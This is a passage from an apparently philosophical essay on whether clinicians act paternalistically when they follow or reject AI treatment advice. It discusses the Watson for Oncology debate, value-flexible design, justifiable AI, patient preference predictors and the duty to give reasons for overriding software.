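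The experiments show how often clinicians adopt wrong answers or dismiss right ones, and a study like that of Vinas and colleagues can show them neglecting evidence they could see. That is good evidence of uncritical deference. But even a perfect measurement of both error rates would not identify paternalism, because a diagnosis is not the patient's to decide and most of these experiments include no patient to consult.

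To study whether clinicians' recommendations fit a patient's values, researchers would have to keep the AI advice the same and vary the patient. They could give clinicians two patients with the same small clot and the same risks, one who fears another clot three times as much as a bleed and one who fears them equally. On the invented figures used earlier, a full dose suits the first patient and monitoring suits the second. If clinicians recommended these different treatments without AI advice, but recommended a full dose to both patients after PE-TER recommended it, the advice would have led them to disregard the patients' values.

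The researchers would still need to know why clinicians followed or rejected the advice, because whether a clinician acted paternalistically depends partly on their reasons. Interviews might help reveal those reasons, but what clinicians say about AI advice may not match what they do with it, as with the radiologists in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues.

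## When following AI advice wrongs the patient

Ethicists who call deference paternalistic usually have treatment recommendations in mind, and they worry about whose values settle the treatment. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. A treatment recommendation depends on value weights, such as how much a clot counts against a bleed.
2. The weights behind this recommendation are not this patient's.
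3. The clinician passes the recommendation on to her as the medical answer.
4. So somebody else's judgement about what matters replaces hers.

Some recommendations don't depend on contested judgments about how to weigh harms. If a full dose of anticoagulant prevented three clots per 100 patients and caused no extra bleeds, anyone who wanted to avoid clots would choose it, however PE-TER's developers had weighted clots against bleeds. The argument applies where each option exposes the patient to a different harm, as in the small-clot case and much cancer treatment.

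The weights the system gives to different outcomes may also happen to match the patient's own. If she wants above all to live longer, a system built to maximise survival may recommend exactly the treatment she would have chosen. But if the clinician never asked what she wanted, the match was luck, and she still had no say in the decision.

Whether following AI advice wrongs the patient depends mostly on how the clinician passes it on. One clinician says, "You need a blood thinner." Another says, "The software recommends a blood thinner, which makes sense if another clot worries you more than a bleed. Does it?" Both relay the same output, but the second lets the patient weigh the risks. The experiments on automation bias make it plausible that many clinicians would not ask, though most of those experiments concerned diagnoses.

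Even if every step is true, the argument does not show that the clinician acted paternalistically. Dr Burke, who followed PE-TER because her waiting room was full, fits all four steps, but neither Dworkin nor Shiffrin would call her a paternalist. A critic must add that the clinician acted for the patient's good or because she thought the patient would judge worse. Writers on medical AI often leave this out, perhaps because they are criticising a style of care more than individual doctors.

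### The dispute over Watson

The best-known version of the argument concerns Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked treatments for cancer patients. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) describes how the program extracted details such as age, cancer stage and test results from the patient's record, which the doctor checked and completed. The program then sorted the treatment options into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), drawing on its training by oncologists at a New York cancer centre and on more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. The doctor could also open the supporting literature and a list of side effects.

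McDougall objected that Watson ranked treatments by a single value, length of life, which the patient had not chosen and which was not identified on the screen. Some people with a terminal illness want more chemotherapy and others want palliative care, but the ranking was the same for both. She also feared that doctors and patients would stop noticing that the choice involved values and would assume the computer had worked out the right answer.

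The value Watson served is harder to identify than it seems. McDougall reports that the program ranked options by statistics on disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning, and she treats this as maximising lifespan. But a treatment may delay a recurrence without making anyone live longer, and a patient who would accept months of side effects for a longer life might not accept them just to delay a relapse. A busy oncologist will probably confuse the two goals as well, since even a careful critic like McDougall does.

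McDougall considers the reply that doctor and patient can discuss the patient's values once they have the list. She answers that this is not shared decision-making, because the patient's values should determine the ranking rather than come up only in response to it. This seems too strict. A patient who sees every option with its likely results, and reorders them by her own values, has made the decision. But McDougall is right that the order itself influences patients. A patient who prefers an option marked red has to argue against a warning, and many patients won't.

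McDougall's remedy was "value-flexible" design, in which a system accepts different values from different users and ranks the options accordingly. An existing method, value-sensitive design, builds human values into a product from the start, but she observed that it concentrates on values people share. Her precedent was a city-planning simulation whose designers refused to favour any party's values and let each party judge the alternatives by its own. She thought a value-flexible system could improve on ordinary practice by prompting doctors to ask about goals they often neglect. PETRUSHKA, which has patients rank the side effects they most want to avoid, is close to what she had in mind.

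Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, raised three objections:

- **Watson was machine learning, not AI.** In his usage, AI imitates human abilities, while machine learning does calculations beyond them, and calling Watson "AI" makes it sound more threatening than it is.
- **Machine learning can make medicine more personal.** A program with enough data and computing power is better placed than an overworked oncologist to take account of a patient's particular wishes.
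- **Advice is not a decision.** Doctors delegate to Watson the task of finding and summarising evidence, and then decide on the treatment together with the patient.

The complaint about terminology is weak, since most people count machine learning as a kind of AI, and a hidden value weight matters whatever the program is called. The point about personalisation is a claim about what such systems could do. McDougall's proposal for value-flexible design assumes that they could personalise advice, and her complaint was that Watson didn't.

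The distinction between advice and decision is more important, because it means that the clinician does not pass the recommendation on as the answer. The software is indeed meant to advise, but the order of its ranked list depends on value weights as well as evidence. Di Nucci adds that doctors have always presented patients with options already ranked, so the worry is not peculiar to software. He is right, and the worry counts against both doctors' rankings and the software's. He hopes that the neutrality of algorithms will reduce doctors' pressure on patients, though he warns in a note that human bias can get into the software.

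Di Nucci ends by suggesting that the real danger may be that adding the patient's point of view to the calculation would make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that such systems are well placed to take in patients' wishes. It also assumes that a purely medical ranking exists. A list of probabilities can be purely medical, or nearly so, such as how many patients in 100 are alive five years after a given treatment and how many have lasting nerve damage. Di Nucci's worry is a good reason for software to report those figures separately from any ranking, so that a doctor can tell the evidence from the judgment about how much each outcome matters.

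McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, replied that Di Nucci had mistaken her for a pessimist about medical AI. She had said that systems like Watson bring both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making, which was already close to Di Nucci's own view.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, tried to make the dispute more precise. They use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy and practical autonomy, which are roughly how well a person's choice reflects her beliefs and values and how able she is to act on it. They argue that the way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, while the way it produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy. For example, colours on a screen might lead a patient to misjudge an option, and a program that never evaluates an option might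 leave her unable to pursue it, even if she thinks clearly.

Debrabander and Mertes also suggest measuring the damage by checking "value-congruence", the extent to which the treatments patients receive match what those patients say matters to them, when Watson is used. Researchers already use this measure to study patient decision aids, such as leaflets that set out the options. It would let a hospital test claims about what the software might do to autonomy.

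Suppose that, of 100 patients with a small clot, 70 have values that favour monitoring and 30 have values that favour a full dose. If clinicians follow PE-TER's recommendation and give everyone a full dose, the treatment matches the patient's values in 30 cases. If they ignore the software and monitor everyone, it matches in 70. The second policy scores much higher on value-congruence, but under both policies clinicians decide without asking the patients. Value-congruence measures whether patients got treatment that suited them, which matters a great deal, but it doesn't measure whether they made the decision.

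Gerdes (2025), in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, defends ranked lists of treatment options. She points out that a patient who receives the options in random order has to compare them two at a time, asking the doctor whether B is better than C, then whether B is better than A, until she is exhausted. Too much information can defeat autonomy just as too little can. Her example is XDECIDE, a cancer care system in which human experts discuss the software's ranking before a report goes to the patient and oncologist, who can each suggest a preferred treatment. She accepts that a ranking nudges people, but thinks the nudge may be justifiable if the order reflects what a rational person would consider in her own best interest.

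Gerdes is right about exhaustion, and a frightened patient with six options needs help ordering them. But rational people with different priorities will order the same options differently, so no single list is one that every rational person would endorse. A doctor could still offer a short list after asking the patient one or two questions about what she most wants to avoid.

Watson is no longer part of the argument. Luxton (2022), in *AI decision-support*, still listed IBM's Watson Health as a commercial supplier of decision support in oncology, but IBM sold much of that business to an investment firm the same year. The dispute has continued because, as Di Nucci said at the time, an argument this general should not depend on one version of one company's program.

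### A duty to follow the better system

Di Nucci assumes that the doctor is free to depart from the advice. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, doubt that she always will be. They argue that if AI systems come to surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have an obligation to align their verdicts with those of the systems, unless something overrides that obligation. They compare this to a general practitioner who is unsure how to read a brain scan and ought to adopt the view of a specialist who has read it.

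That obligation conflicts with patient-centred medicine, which asks doctor and patient to reach a decision from a shared understanding of the illness and the options. If the system is opaque, the doctor has no understanding to share. Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary. A network trained on the records of millions of people estimates that she has a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer, based on hundreds of variables whose connection to the disease nobody can explain. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can only answer that the system is very rarely wrong.

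Bjerring and Busch's objection differs from McDougall's. They concede that doctor and patient can still discuss values, and that if a system built to eradicate disease recommends something Mary would hate, she and her doctor can look for an alternative. They think the conflict is over explanation. The double mastectomy Holm discusses comes from a second version of Mary's case, in which she would prefer a hormonal treatment that the system ranks lower.

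They also answer the familiar point that medicine is full of treatments nobody understands. When a doctor prescribes a drug whose mechanism is unknown, she can at least say who took part in the trials and how researchers measured the effect. A network, they say, may rely on a jumble of features such as coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy. The difference is real but smaller than they suggest, because researchers can report the same basic facts about a network. If researchers have followed up the women it put at about 90% risk, Mary's doctor can tell her who those women were and how many became ill. But he can't tell her which of her own characteristics raised the estimate, and she needs to know that if she hopes to do something about them.

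The dilemma also shrinks once we separate predicting outcomes from choosing a treatment. Suppose the network predicts that Mary has a 90% chance of being free of cancer in ten years if she has surgery and a 75% chance if she has hormonal treatment. (These figures are invented.) A doctor who has a duty to trust the more accurate source must accept both figures, but she has no duty to recommend surgery, because the network cannot be accurate about whether 15 percentage points are worth the loss of both breasts. She can fulfil her duty and leave the choice to Mary. The conflict returns in full only if the system recommends a treatment without giving any figures.

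Bjerring and Busch identify a remaining temptation for a doctor who believes the system's recommendation is the best available but expects her patient to distrust anything that nobody can explain. She might recommend a treatment she thinks is worse because the patient is more likely to accept it. They present this as a trade-off between accuracy and trust. It can also be paternalistic, if the doctor withholds the better option because she has decided that the patient would react badly to it.

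### Double and algorithmic paternalism

Lorenzini and colleagues (2023) describe what can happen when hospitals value accuracy and neglect explanation. As Gerdes summarises their argument, the result is a "double paternalism". The doctor follows the system's accurate recommendations, which she can't understand. She then informs the patient, who follows her.

The picture of double paternalism describes well how control can be lost at two points, but the two losses may not both be paternalism. The doctor who follows the system gives up some of her professional judgement, but nobody has interfered with her for her own good, and the treatment doesn't concern her own interests. On Dworkin's account, her deference is closer to abdication. Shiffrin's account could apply if hospital managers required her to follow the system because they thought her judgement inferior, since deciding what to recommend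 is legitimately within a doctor's control. So when doctors are treated paternalistically, it is usually by managers.

The lower half depends on what the doctor says to the patient. If she presents both options, a patient who takes her advice is following a doctor in the usual way. Explaining the system's output would not be enough to remove the problem. Even if a program that maximised survival showed the doctor exactly how it reached its recommendation, she could still impose it on a patient who cared more about comfort.

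McCradden and Kirsch (2023) propose in their paper's title that health AI should incorporate "patient wisdom" to remedy what they call "algorithmic paternalism". Their approach focuses on how people build the software, before any clinician sees its output. A patient may know things that aren't in any record, for example that her last bleed began with a headache she ignored, or that it left her afraid to go out alone. If the developers never collected that kind of knowledge, a clinician who defers to the system will leave it out too, even if she speaks kindly to the patient.

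This fault is serious, but it often arises from gaps in hospital records. Hospitals record potassium levels and dates of death because they need them, but they seldom record what patients fear. Developers who train a system on those records leave out patients' knowledge without having judged its worth. They would come closer to paternalism if they had considered including it and decided that patients' opinions would only make the result worse.

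### Decisions that are justifiable to the patient

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer offer a test that does not depend on anyone's motives. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024), which includes the example of Alice and her granddaughter, they hold that a medical decision is justifiable to the patient only if it is compatible with her values and preferences and she can see that it is. The full dose fails this test for a patient who dreads another bleed. It also fails for a patient whose values and preferences it fits, if she has been told only that the computer chose it.

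They deny that transparency would help, because explaining how a program calculated its answer doesn't show the patient whether the treatment fits her life. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, give examples of explanations from clinical AI, such as highlighted passages of text or a table of measurements that fall within certain limits. A doctor may find these useful, but Alice couldn't learn from either whether she is likely to meet her granddaughter.

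Their alternative is a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI. An ordinary black box makes the recommendation, and a second model, trained on medicine and moral philosophy among other things, produces an argument for why it is right. The argument need not describe how the black box worked. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu sketched the idea earlier in *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, comparing it to a program that identifies a bird as a western grebe and then points to its long white neck, yellow beak and red eyes.

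In that sketch, the second part gave a medical reason, mainly to expose mistakes. For example, a well-known algorithm predicted that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, because doctors had treated them more aggressively in the past. Any doctor who saw the reasoning would know not to withhold treatment from them. The 2024 paper extends the idea to reasons about values, which makes it relevant to paternalism.

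In 2026, two of the three philosophers went further and argued that a justifiable system need not be transparent. They imagine Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years but would leave him with nausea and mouth ulcers, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy the food he shares with his community. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. The system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which correlates with several factors relevant to his case. If Susan and Dave were given an explanation, they would learn that his ethnicity had influenced the recommendation and might well reject it. They would learn from a justification that chemotherapy would take away what he most enjoys.

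The case supports the distinction between explaining and justifying, but it also shows the danger of substituting a stereotype for a patient's values. The system has information about which group Dave belongs to, but not about his love of food. Another man from the same group might not care what he eats, yet the second model could still generate a moving story about shared meals for him. Either man could correct the story if someone invited him to. If Susan had first asked Dave what he could not bear to lose, she would have needed much less help from the software.

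One objection is that a second model will produce a plausible argument even when the recommendation is wrong. The philosophers accept this risk but reply that how good a justification is and whether people can recognise a bad one are separate questions. They add that nobody has to give up reliability to get justifiability, and that people are better at finding errors in other people's arguments than at constructing sound ones themselves. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, however, written explanations made members of the public more likely to follow the software when it was wrong, which casts doubt on this last point. Patients may be better at judging arguments about their own values, which they know better than the software does, but it isn't safe to assume so.

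They also claim that reasons can sometimes outweigh a better track record. Suppose one program is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons, and another is right 80% of the time and gives reasons. If the second program's argument reveals a mistake in the first program's answer, they say one should side with the second. This can happen, but it should be rare. If there are only two options and the programs' errors are independent, the first program is right in about 96% of the cases where they disagree. A doctor would need a very convincing argument to side with the second program.

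*Three Observations about Justifying AI* considers whether the patient's consent would solve the problem. A doctor might say that she favours treatment X and explain why, but add that an algorithm with a better record than most clinicians favours treatment Y for reasons nobody can give. The side effects are similar, and the patient chooses. Muralidharan and colleagues list the limits of this approach: some patients lack capacity, a doctor choosing which of two patients to treat can't leave the choice to either of them, and most people are poorly placed to judge a new technology. Another difficulty is that, because the side effects are similar, the main question left is which treatment is more likely to work, and a patient's values don't answer that. Asking her to choose is honest, but her doctor is better equipped to answer the question.

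Whether a decision is justifiable to the patient and whether it is paternalistic are separate questions. Dr Burke's hurried prescription is not justifiable to the patient, though Dr Burke is no paternalist. A doctor who decides for a patient because he thinks she would dither, and then shows her that the treatment fits everything she values, passes the test of justifiability but has still taken the decision from her. So the test can't replace the objection to paternalism, but it does explain why a patient can object to her doctor's deference to the AI even when she can't say anything about the doctor's motives.

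### Predicting what a patient would want

A patient preference predictor is a program that estimates what treatment an incapacitated patient would choose if she could. In 2022, Ferrario and colleagues proposed using AI to predict preferences about goals of care, such as whether a patient would want doctors to prolong her life or only to keep her comfortable. Part of the case for the proposal was that relatives, who usually speak for such patients, are biased judges of what the patient would want.

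This looks like the opposite of Watson's fault, because the aim is to recover the patient's judgement. Acting for someone who can't decide is also at most soft paternalism, which hardly anyone opposes in principle. Yet one of the published replies is titled *Artificial intelligence paternalism*, and the charge is not absurd.

One reason is that a predictor may be based only on what people like the patient want. In an invented example, 80 in every 100 such people would refuse resuscitation, so a simple predictor answers "refuse" for all of them and is right 80 times. Relatives are right in 70% of cases, whatever the patient's view. The predictor does better overall, but it is wrong about all 20 people who would want resuscitation, while relatives are right about 14 of them. A predictor with more personal data would do better for this minority. A clinician who followed the simple predictor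 over a daughter who says, "My mother was never like other people," would be treating the mother as a typical member of her group when she could no longer object.

The patient may also have cared about who decides. Many people would rather have a husband or daughter decide for them, even knowing that this person might get it wrong. Suppose a patient has appointed her daughter to speak for her, and a doctor overrules the daughter because the software is more accurate. The doctor has then overridden the mother's choice of decision-maker in order to follow a prediction of what she would choose. That is much closer to paternalism than the prediction itself is. The same objection would not apply if the software informed the daughter, who could then say where the prediction was wrong about her mother.

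The program's accuracy is hard to establish. Researchers can ask healthy people what they would want after a severe stroke and check whether the program predicts their answers. But people who have lived through an illness sometimes value life with a disability more than they expected to, and a program that perfectly predicted their earlier answers would reproduce that mistake.

One critic of the proposal objected that if doctors may set aside what relatives say because relatives are biased, the same reasoning seems to let them set aside the considered preferences of competent patients, who are biased too. But the reasoning doesn't extend so easily to patients. A daughter's view of her mother's wishes carries weight mainly because she is likely to know them, so it carries less weight when there is evidence that she doesn't. A competent patient's authority over her own treatment doesn't depend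 on her being a good forecaster, unless the best judge argument is all that supports it.

### Who the paternalist is

On Dworkin's or Shiffrin's account, a program like PE-TER can't be the paternalist, though the phrase "computer knows best" suggests it is, because it has no view of the patient's good and no low opinion of her judgement. Either someone else is the paternalist or no one is. Neither philosopher discusses this question, so what follows applies their accounts to it.

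Developers choose what the system maximises. If they choose survival because hospital records contain dates of death, they have made a value judgement unintentionally, and perhaps carelessly. Suppose instead that they consider letting patients give more weight to comfort, but decide against it because they think frightened patients give up too easily. This is paternalism at a distance, since they are acting for the good of people they will never meet and have little faith in those people's judgement. A government does much the same when it taxes cigarettes to discourage smoking. The developers' decision reaches the patient only through a clinician, who could still ask her what she wants.

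Hospitals decide how easy it is for clinicians to ask patients what they want. A hospital might set up its ordering screen so that a full dose takes one click and monitoring requires a written reason. The motive is paternalistic if managers did this because they think patients refuse blood thinners out of foolish fear. If they did it to avoid lawsuits, the motive is not paternalistic, though patients may still lose options. The hospital's position also affects how much one can expect of the clinician, since a doctor with no oncologist to consult has little basis for questioning the ranking on her screen. Di Nucci mentions IBM's efforts to sell Watson to smaller health systems and to those of poorer countries, and considers the political and economic worries about such dependence more serious than the ethical ones.

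The clinician is usually the last person with a chance to notice that the recommendation doesn't suit the patient, so she is the natural person to blame, and sometimes she deserves it. Whatever the developers intended, Dr Ames acted paternalistically when she withheld the alternative because she thought PE-TER's recommendation was best for the patient.

A patient can also lose a decision that was hers without anyone having acted paternalistically. Suppose the developers used the data they had, the hospital copied the maker's default settings, and the clinician had six minutes. The patient can reasonably object to losing the decision, but none of them thought they knew better than she did.

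### When the patient wants the doctor to defer

Some patients would gladly hand over the decision. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge in a note that people with cancer differ in how much they want to be involved in decisions about it. If a patient says, "Just do what the computer recommends," a doctor who does so has her consent and therefore, on Dworkin's account, does not act paternalistically.

Whether following AI advice wrongs a patient depends largely on what she thinks she is agreeing to. Someone who believes that the software finds "the best treatment" may not realise that it finds the treatment with the longest disease-free survival. Her doctor can briefly explain this and ask whether that is what she wants. If she says yes, she has adopted the priorities built into the software, and following the recommendation respects her choice even if the doctor would have chosen differently. If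 she says that she doesn't want to think about it, he should not force the discussion on her, but he should be slower to follow a recommendation that conflicts with something she has already told him, such as that she never wants to have another bleed.

A patient who asks the doctor to decide himself has not given the same permission. If he merely copies the AI's recommendation, he fails to do what she asked, although he does not override her.

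Neither kind of permission excuses carelessness. A patient who lets the software choose her treatment has not agreed to let her doctor ignore signs that it has mixed up her record with someone else's, or that its developers never tested it on people with failing kidneys like hers. A doctor who follows the software's advice without checking for such problems may no longer be acting paternalistically, but can still be negligent.

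### When the advice is only a diagnosis

The argument about value weights is much weaker when the software reports a finding, because whether there is a clot is not the patient's decision. If Dr Parker accepts a detector's report that she had good reason to doubt, she is careless with the patient's health but does not take over the patient's decision.

*Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics*, a handbook for practitioners, takes the stricter view that physicians should always consider the patient's perspective, even on issues that look value-neutral at first glance. This is good advice for the decisions surrounding a diagnosis. A patient may have views on whether to have the scan, how many false alarms she would accept to avoid a missed clot, and whether she wants to know about a tiny abnormality that may never harm her. A woman in Mary's position might have preferred not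 to learn that her risk was 92%. A doctor who runs the program without asking her has made that choice for her before there is any output to defer to.

A diagnosis can also determine the treatment by default. In many hospitals, a report of pulmonary embolism leads straight to a blood thinner, because that is the usual treatment. A clinician who defers to the AI only on whether there is a clot, which may be perfectly reasonable, can then end up prescribing a drug without anyone having weighed the risk of a further clot against the risk of a bleed. The detector recommended no treatment, so the value judgment came from the habit of treating every clot the same way, as it would have if a radiologist had found the clot.

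## When rejecting AI advice wrongs the patient

A doctor who sets AI advice aside can also take a decision away from her patient. Writers on medical AI have said far less about this than about deference, and none of them seems to have argued directly that rejection is paternalistic. But the general accounts of paternalism apply to a doctor who trusts only herself as well as to one who trusts only the software. On those accounts, a critic could put the charge against rejection like this:

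1. The AI advice was relevant to the patient's decision and reliable enough to matter.
2. The clinician dismissed it without asking whether it was reliable for this patient or whether it fitted her values.
3. As a result, the patient never learned of an option or a risk that she might have acted on.
4. So the clinician's judgement settled a matter that was the patient's to decide.

The third step often fails. Dr Parker can reject PE-TER's recommendation and still tell her patient about the full dose, which is a reasonable option whatever the program recommends. The patient then loses very little. The patient loses more if Dr Parker also fails to mention the full dose, or if PE-TER had detected a risk that nobody else had noticed.

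Suppose PE-TER estimates this patient's risk of a further clot at 8% under monitoring and 2% on a full dose, while Dr Parker assumes the 4% and 1% used earlier. They agree that the bleeding risks are 1% and 6%. If the patient thinks a clot and a bleed are equally bad, the expected harm on Dr Parker's figures is 5 under monitoring and 7 on the full dose, so monitoring is better. On PE-TER's figures it is 9 under monitoring and 8 on the full dose, so the full dose is better. If Dr Parker ignores PE-TER's higher clot estimates, the patient may choose the wrong treatment by the patient's own standards, even if Dr Parker describes both options, asks about her fears and respects her answer.

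That would be a serious failure, but not necessarily paternalism. The four steps leave out the clinician's reasons, as does the argument against deference.

### Three reasons for overruling PE-TER

Dr Parker might order monitoring because the patient fears bleeding. She asks the patient what happened last time, explains what another clot could do, and describes both options. The patient says she would rather risk the clot. Dr Parker can accept all of PE-TER's figures and still reject its recommendation, because it doesn't fit how the patient weighs the two risks. Creel, a researcher quoted by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), makes a similar point about diagnosis, that some patients want to avoid a missed disease whatever it takes, while others care most about staying out of hospital.

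Rejecting the advice this way respects the patient, as long as the conversation takes place. If Dr Parker hears that the patient worries about blood thinners and goes straight to monitoring, she is only guessing how much the patient minds a bleed. The earlier bleed might have followed a dosing error that nobody would repeat, and the patient might feel differently if she knew that.

Suppose instead that Dr Parker overrules PE-TER because she distrusts machines. She doesn't look at its track record and would have dismissed the opposite recommendation just as quickly. She may believe that she is protecting her patient from bad software. But deciding which evidence to rely on is part of a doctor's job, and she hasn't compared her own judgement with the patient's. Her fault is closer to negligence than to paternalism, because she didn't check whether a source that might have corrected her was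 reliable.

Doctors who seem to distrust AI may instead be overrating their own judgment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. Fact-checkers aren't doctors, but the experiments on clinicians also found that they rejected a good deal of correct advice. A hospital might persuade a doctor who distrusts PE-TER with evidence that it works, but it needs to show a doctor who overrates her own judgment how often her overrides turned out badly.

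In the third version, Dr Parker thinks the patient would choose badly if told about the AI's recommendation. She has looked into PE-TER's record, found that it does well with elderly patients who have bled before, and concluded that there is a reasonable case for the full dose. She still prefers monitoring, and expects that the patient would set aside her own doubts and take the drug because a computer recommended it. So Dr Parker tells her that doctors simply monitor clots this small, and doesn't mention the alternative.

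This is plainly paternalistic. Dr Parker withholds an option the patient has a right to hear about, without her consent and for her own good, which meets Dworkin's definition. She does it because she thinks her own judgement is better than the patient's on a matter within the patient's control, which meets Shiffrin's. Unlike the verdict on Dr Dunn, who hid the software's advice to spare a patient worry, this verdict doesn't depend on whether patients have a right to hear about AI advice, because a patient is entitled to know about a reasonable alternative wherever the idea came from.

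Yet this Dr Parker has not rejected the advice uncritically. She checked its reliability, and she may have a good idea of what the patient values. The second step of the argument is therefore false in the clearest case of paternalism. It is true of the doctor who distrusts machines, but that doctor is probably not a paternalist. The argument would be better if this step were instead that the clinician withheld the option because she trusted her own judgement over the patient's.

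*Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives an account of hard paternalism that mentions consent, and it fits Dr Parker well. The article's first definition of paternalism, acting in someone's best interests against their expressed preference, does not fit her, because her patient has expressed no preference about a treatment the patient has never heard of. But under that definition, a doctor could avoid being paternalistic by concealing the choice thoroughly enough, which seems a good reason to prefer definitions based on consent.

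A milder case is harder to judge. Dr Parker might describe both treatments fairly but leave out PE-TER's recommendation, because she thinks patients give computers too much credit. The patient can still choose either treatment, but the doctor has withheld evidence to improve the patient's reasoning, which is epistemic paternalism. It would usually be better to mention the recommendation and add that it doesn't take into account how the patient feels about bleeding.

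*Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department* reports that health professionals disagree about sharing AI-based information with patients, and regards this as inconsistent with respect for patients' autonomy. It also recognises that some patients would rather not know. A doctor has permission to withhold the numbers if she asks first and the patient declines to hear them, but Dr Parker never asked.

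### A freedom that exists for the patient

In *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, Funer and Wiesing (2024) distinguish a doctor's personal autonomy, which lets her decline to perform an abortion on grounds of conscience, from her professional autonomy, the freedom to judge what a patient needs and to propose it. She has professional autonomy because no general rule can cover every patient's circumstances and wishes. It is a "purposeful autonomy", and it deserves protection only as far as it serves the patient better than the alternatives would. A doctor who rejects AI advice therefore can't defend her decision just by saying that she is entitled to her clinical judgement and owes nobody an account of it.

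A patient's autonomy, unlike a doctor's discretion, includes the freedom to decide against good reasons. If Dr Parker's patient says, "I don't trust computers, so I won't take what it recommends," she is within her rights, and the doctor may only try to persuade her. Dr Parker has no right to overrule PE-TER on the same grounds, because her discretion exists to help the patient, and her distrust of computers doesn't do that.

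Funer and Wiesing conclude that a doctor has no right to ignore AI support that serves a particular patient's health and wishes. She has a right, and sometimes a duty, not to follow it if she has arguments that it doesn't recommend what is best in this case. They accept only reasons based on the patient's characteristics, preferences and abilities, not financial incentives or flaws in the decision process.

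Funer and Wiesing's account goes further than the usual guidance that doctors must be able to override AI, because it implies that overriding without a reason is wrong even when nobody is harmed. It doesn't imply that such overriding is paternalistic. The only paternalism they mention is the impersonal application of AI recommendations against a patient's preferences. Their account is about the misuse of a power held for another person's benefit. A trustee who ignored a sound valuation of the family house for no good reason would misuse his power in much the same way.

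Their condition is also demanding, because the duty to take AI support seriously depends on proof that doctors reach better decisions with it than without it, judged by the patient's well-being and will. A study that counted only survival would not provide that proof for a patient who cares more about avoiding another bleed. Few systems that recommend treatments could meet this standard now, although a well-tested clot detector might.

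Requiring clinicians to give a reason for rejecting AI advice should not mean requiring proof. Funer and Wiesing note that people who disagree with an AI recommendation often have to produce far more and better evidence than went into the recommendation. They worry that AI advice may become a "quasi-command" without legal protection for doctors who depart from it. For Dr Parker, a sentence in the notes should be enough: "Stable, bled badly in the past, prefers monitoring after discussing both."

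### What can be said for the doctor

Doctors routinely discount sources without telling their patients. Dr Parker might ignore a blood result because the sample was spoiled, a trainee's hunch because the trainee hadn't examined the patient, and a guideline because a newer one has replaced it. Hearing about each of these would tire a patient and teach them little. If AI advice is one more source, it is hard to see why rejecting it should be treated differently.

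The objection is right about sources, but the complaint against the paternalistic Dr Parker is that she hid a treatment. If a doctor has good grounds for thinking that PE-TER misread the scan, she has learned of no new option or risk to pass on. But if she thinks PE-TER may well be right about the danger of another clot, she has a risk to tell the patient about, and she can do so without naming the software. Pozzi and colleagues think she sometimes owes the patient more. On their view, she has a duty of transparency when she and the system agree about the evidence but not about the treatment, and this duty would disappear if she could simply declare the output void.

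Doctors can also defend rejecting AI advice by appealing to tacit knowledge. After years on the wards, a doctor may sense that a patient is sicker or less sick than the measurements indicate, without being able to explain how. Bjerring and Busch allow that such know-how can excuse a doctor who departs from a superior system's advice. Pozzi and colleagues object to the word "excuse" because it implies that the doctor should have followed the advice but can be forgiven for not doing so. They think trained intuition is itself evidence, as are patients' accounts of living with their illness.

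Such evidence can justify overruling even an accurate program. Suppose a program gives the right advice to 94 patients in 100. Ten of the 100 have out-of-date medication lists, and five of the program's six mistakes involve those ten. When a patient mentions that she stopped taking two of her tablets in March, her doctor learns that she belongs to a group for whom the program is right only half the time. Overruling it may then be sensible, and its 94% overall success rate is not a reason to follow its advice in her case.

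Intuition is harder to assess than a remark about tablets, because a trained sense that something is wrong can feel exactly like a prejudice or a habit, and the doctor can't tell them apart by introspection. A hospital could assess her hunches better by having her record them before she sees the AI advice and comparing both with what happened to the patients. Dr Parker may be able to judge by intuition how ill her patient is, but she can't judge by intuition, however good, how much the patient minds bleeding, so it gives her no reason to keep quiet about the full dose.

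Clinicians sometimes have a duty to reject AI advice. Funer and Wiesing point out that an AI cannot take account of people missing from its training data or facts that nobody measured. The trans woman in Hirmiz's example would suffer if her doctor followed advice to lower her oestrogen. A doctor who overrules a system because it does badly with patients like hers is not rejecting its advice uncritically, because she has checked whether it works for them.

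She also has to ask how often she is wrong about those patients herself. Suppose a system is wrong about 5% of patients in general and 15% of patients with failing kidneys. If doctors are wrong about 20% of the patients with failing kidneys, ignoring the system will make their care worse, even though it is less accurate for them than for patients in general. This can easily happen, because the groups missing from a system's training data are often missing from clinical trials and textbooks too.

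### When the software is more accurate than the doctor

As AI systems improve, careless rejection does more harm. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a doctor reviews 10,000 pieces of yes-or-no advice and rejects half of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones.

| Share of advice that is right | Wrong advice she corrects | Right advice she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 160 |
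| 96% | 200 | 192 |
| 99.9% | 5 | 200 |

Her overrides prevent far more mistakes than they cause when she uses the weakest system, but with the strongest, about 40 out of every 41 overrides are mistakes, even though she is no more careless. She might become more reluctant to overrule as the system improves, and the five errors she catches could be disasters that outweigh the 200 she introduces. But a doctor needs a better reason to overrule a very accurate system than to overrule a mediocre one.

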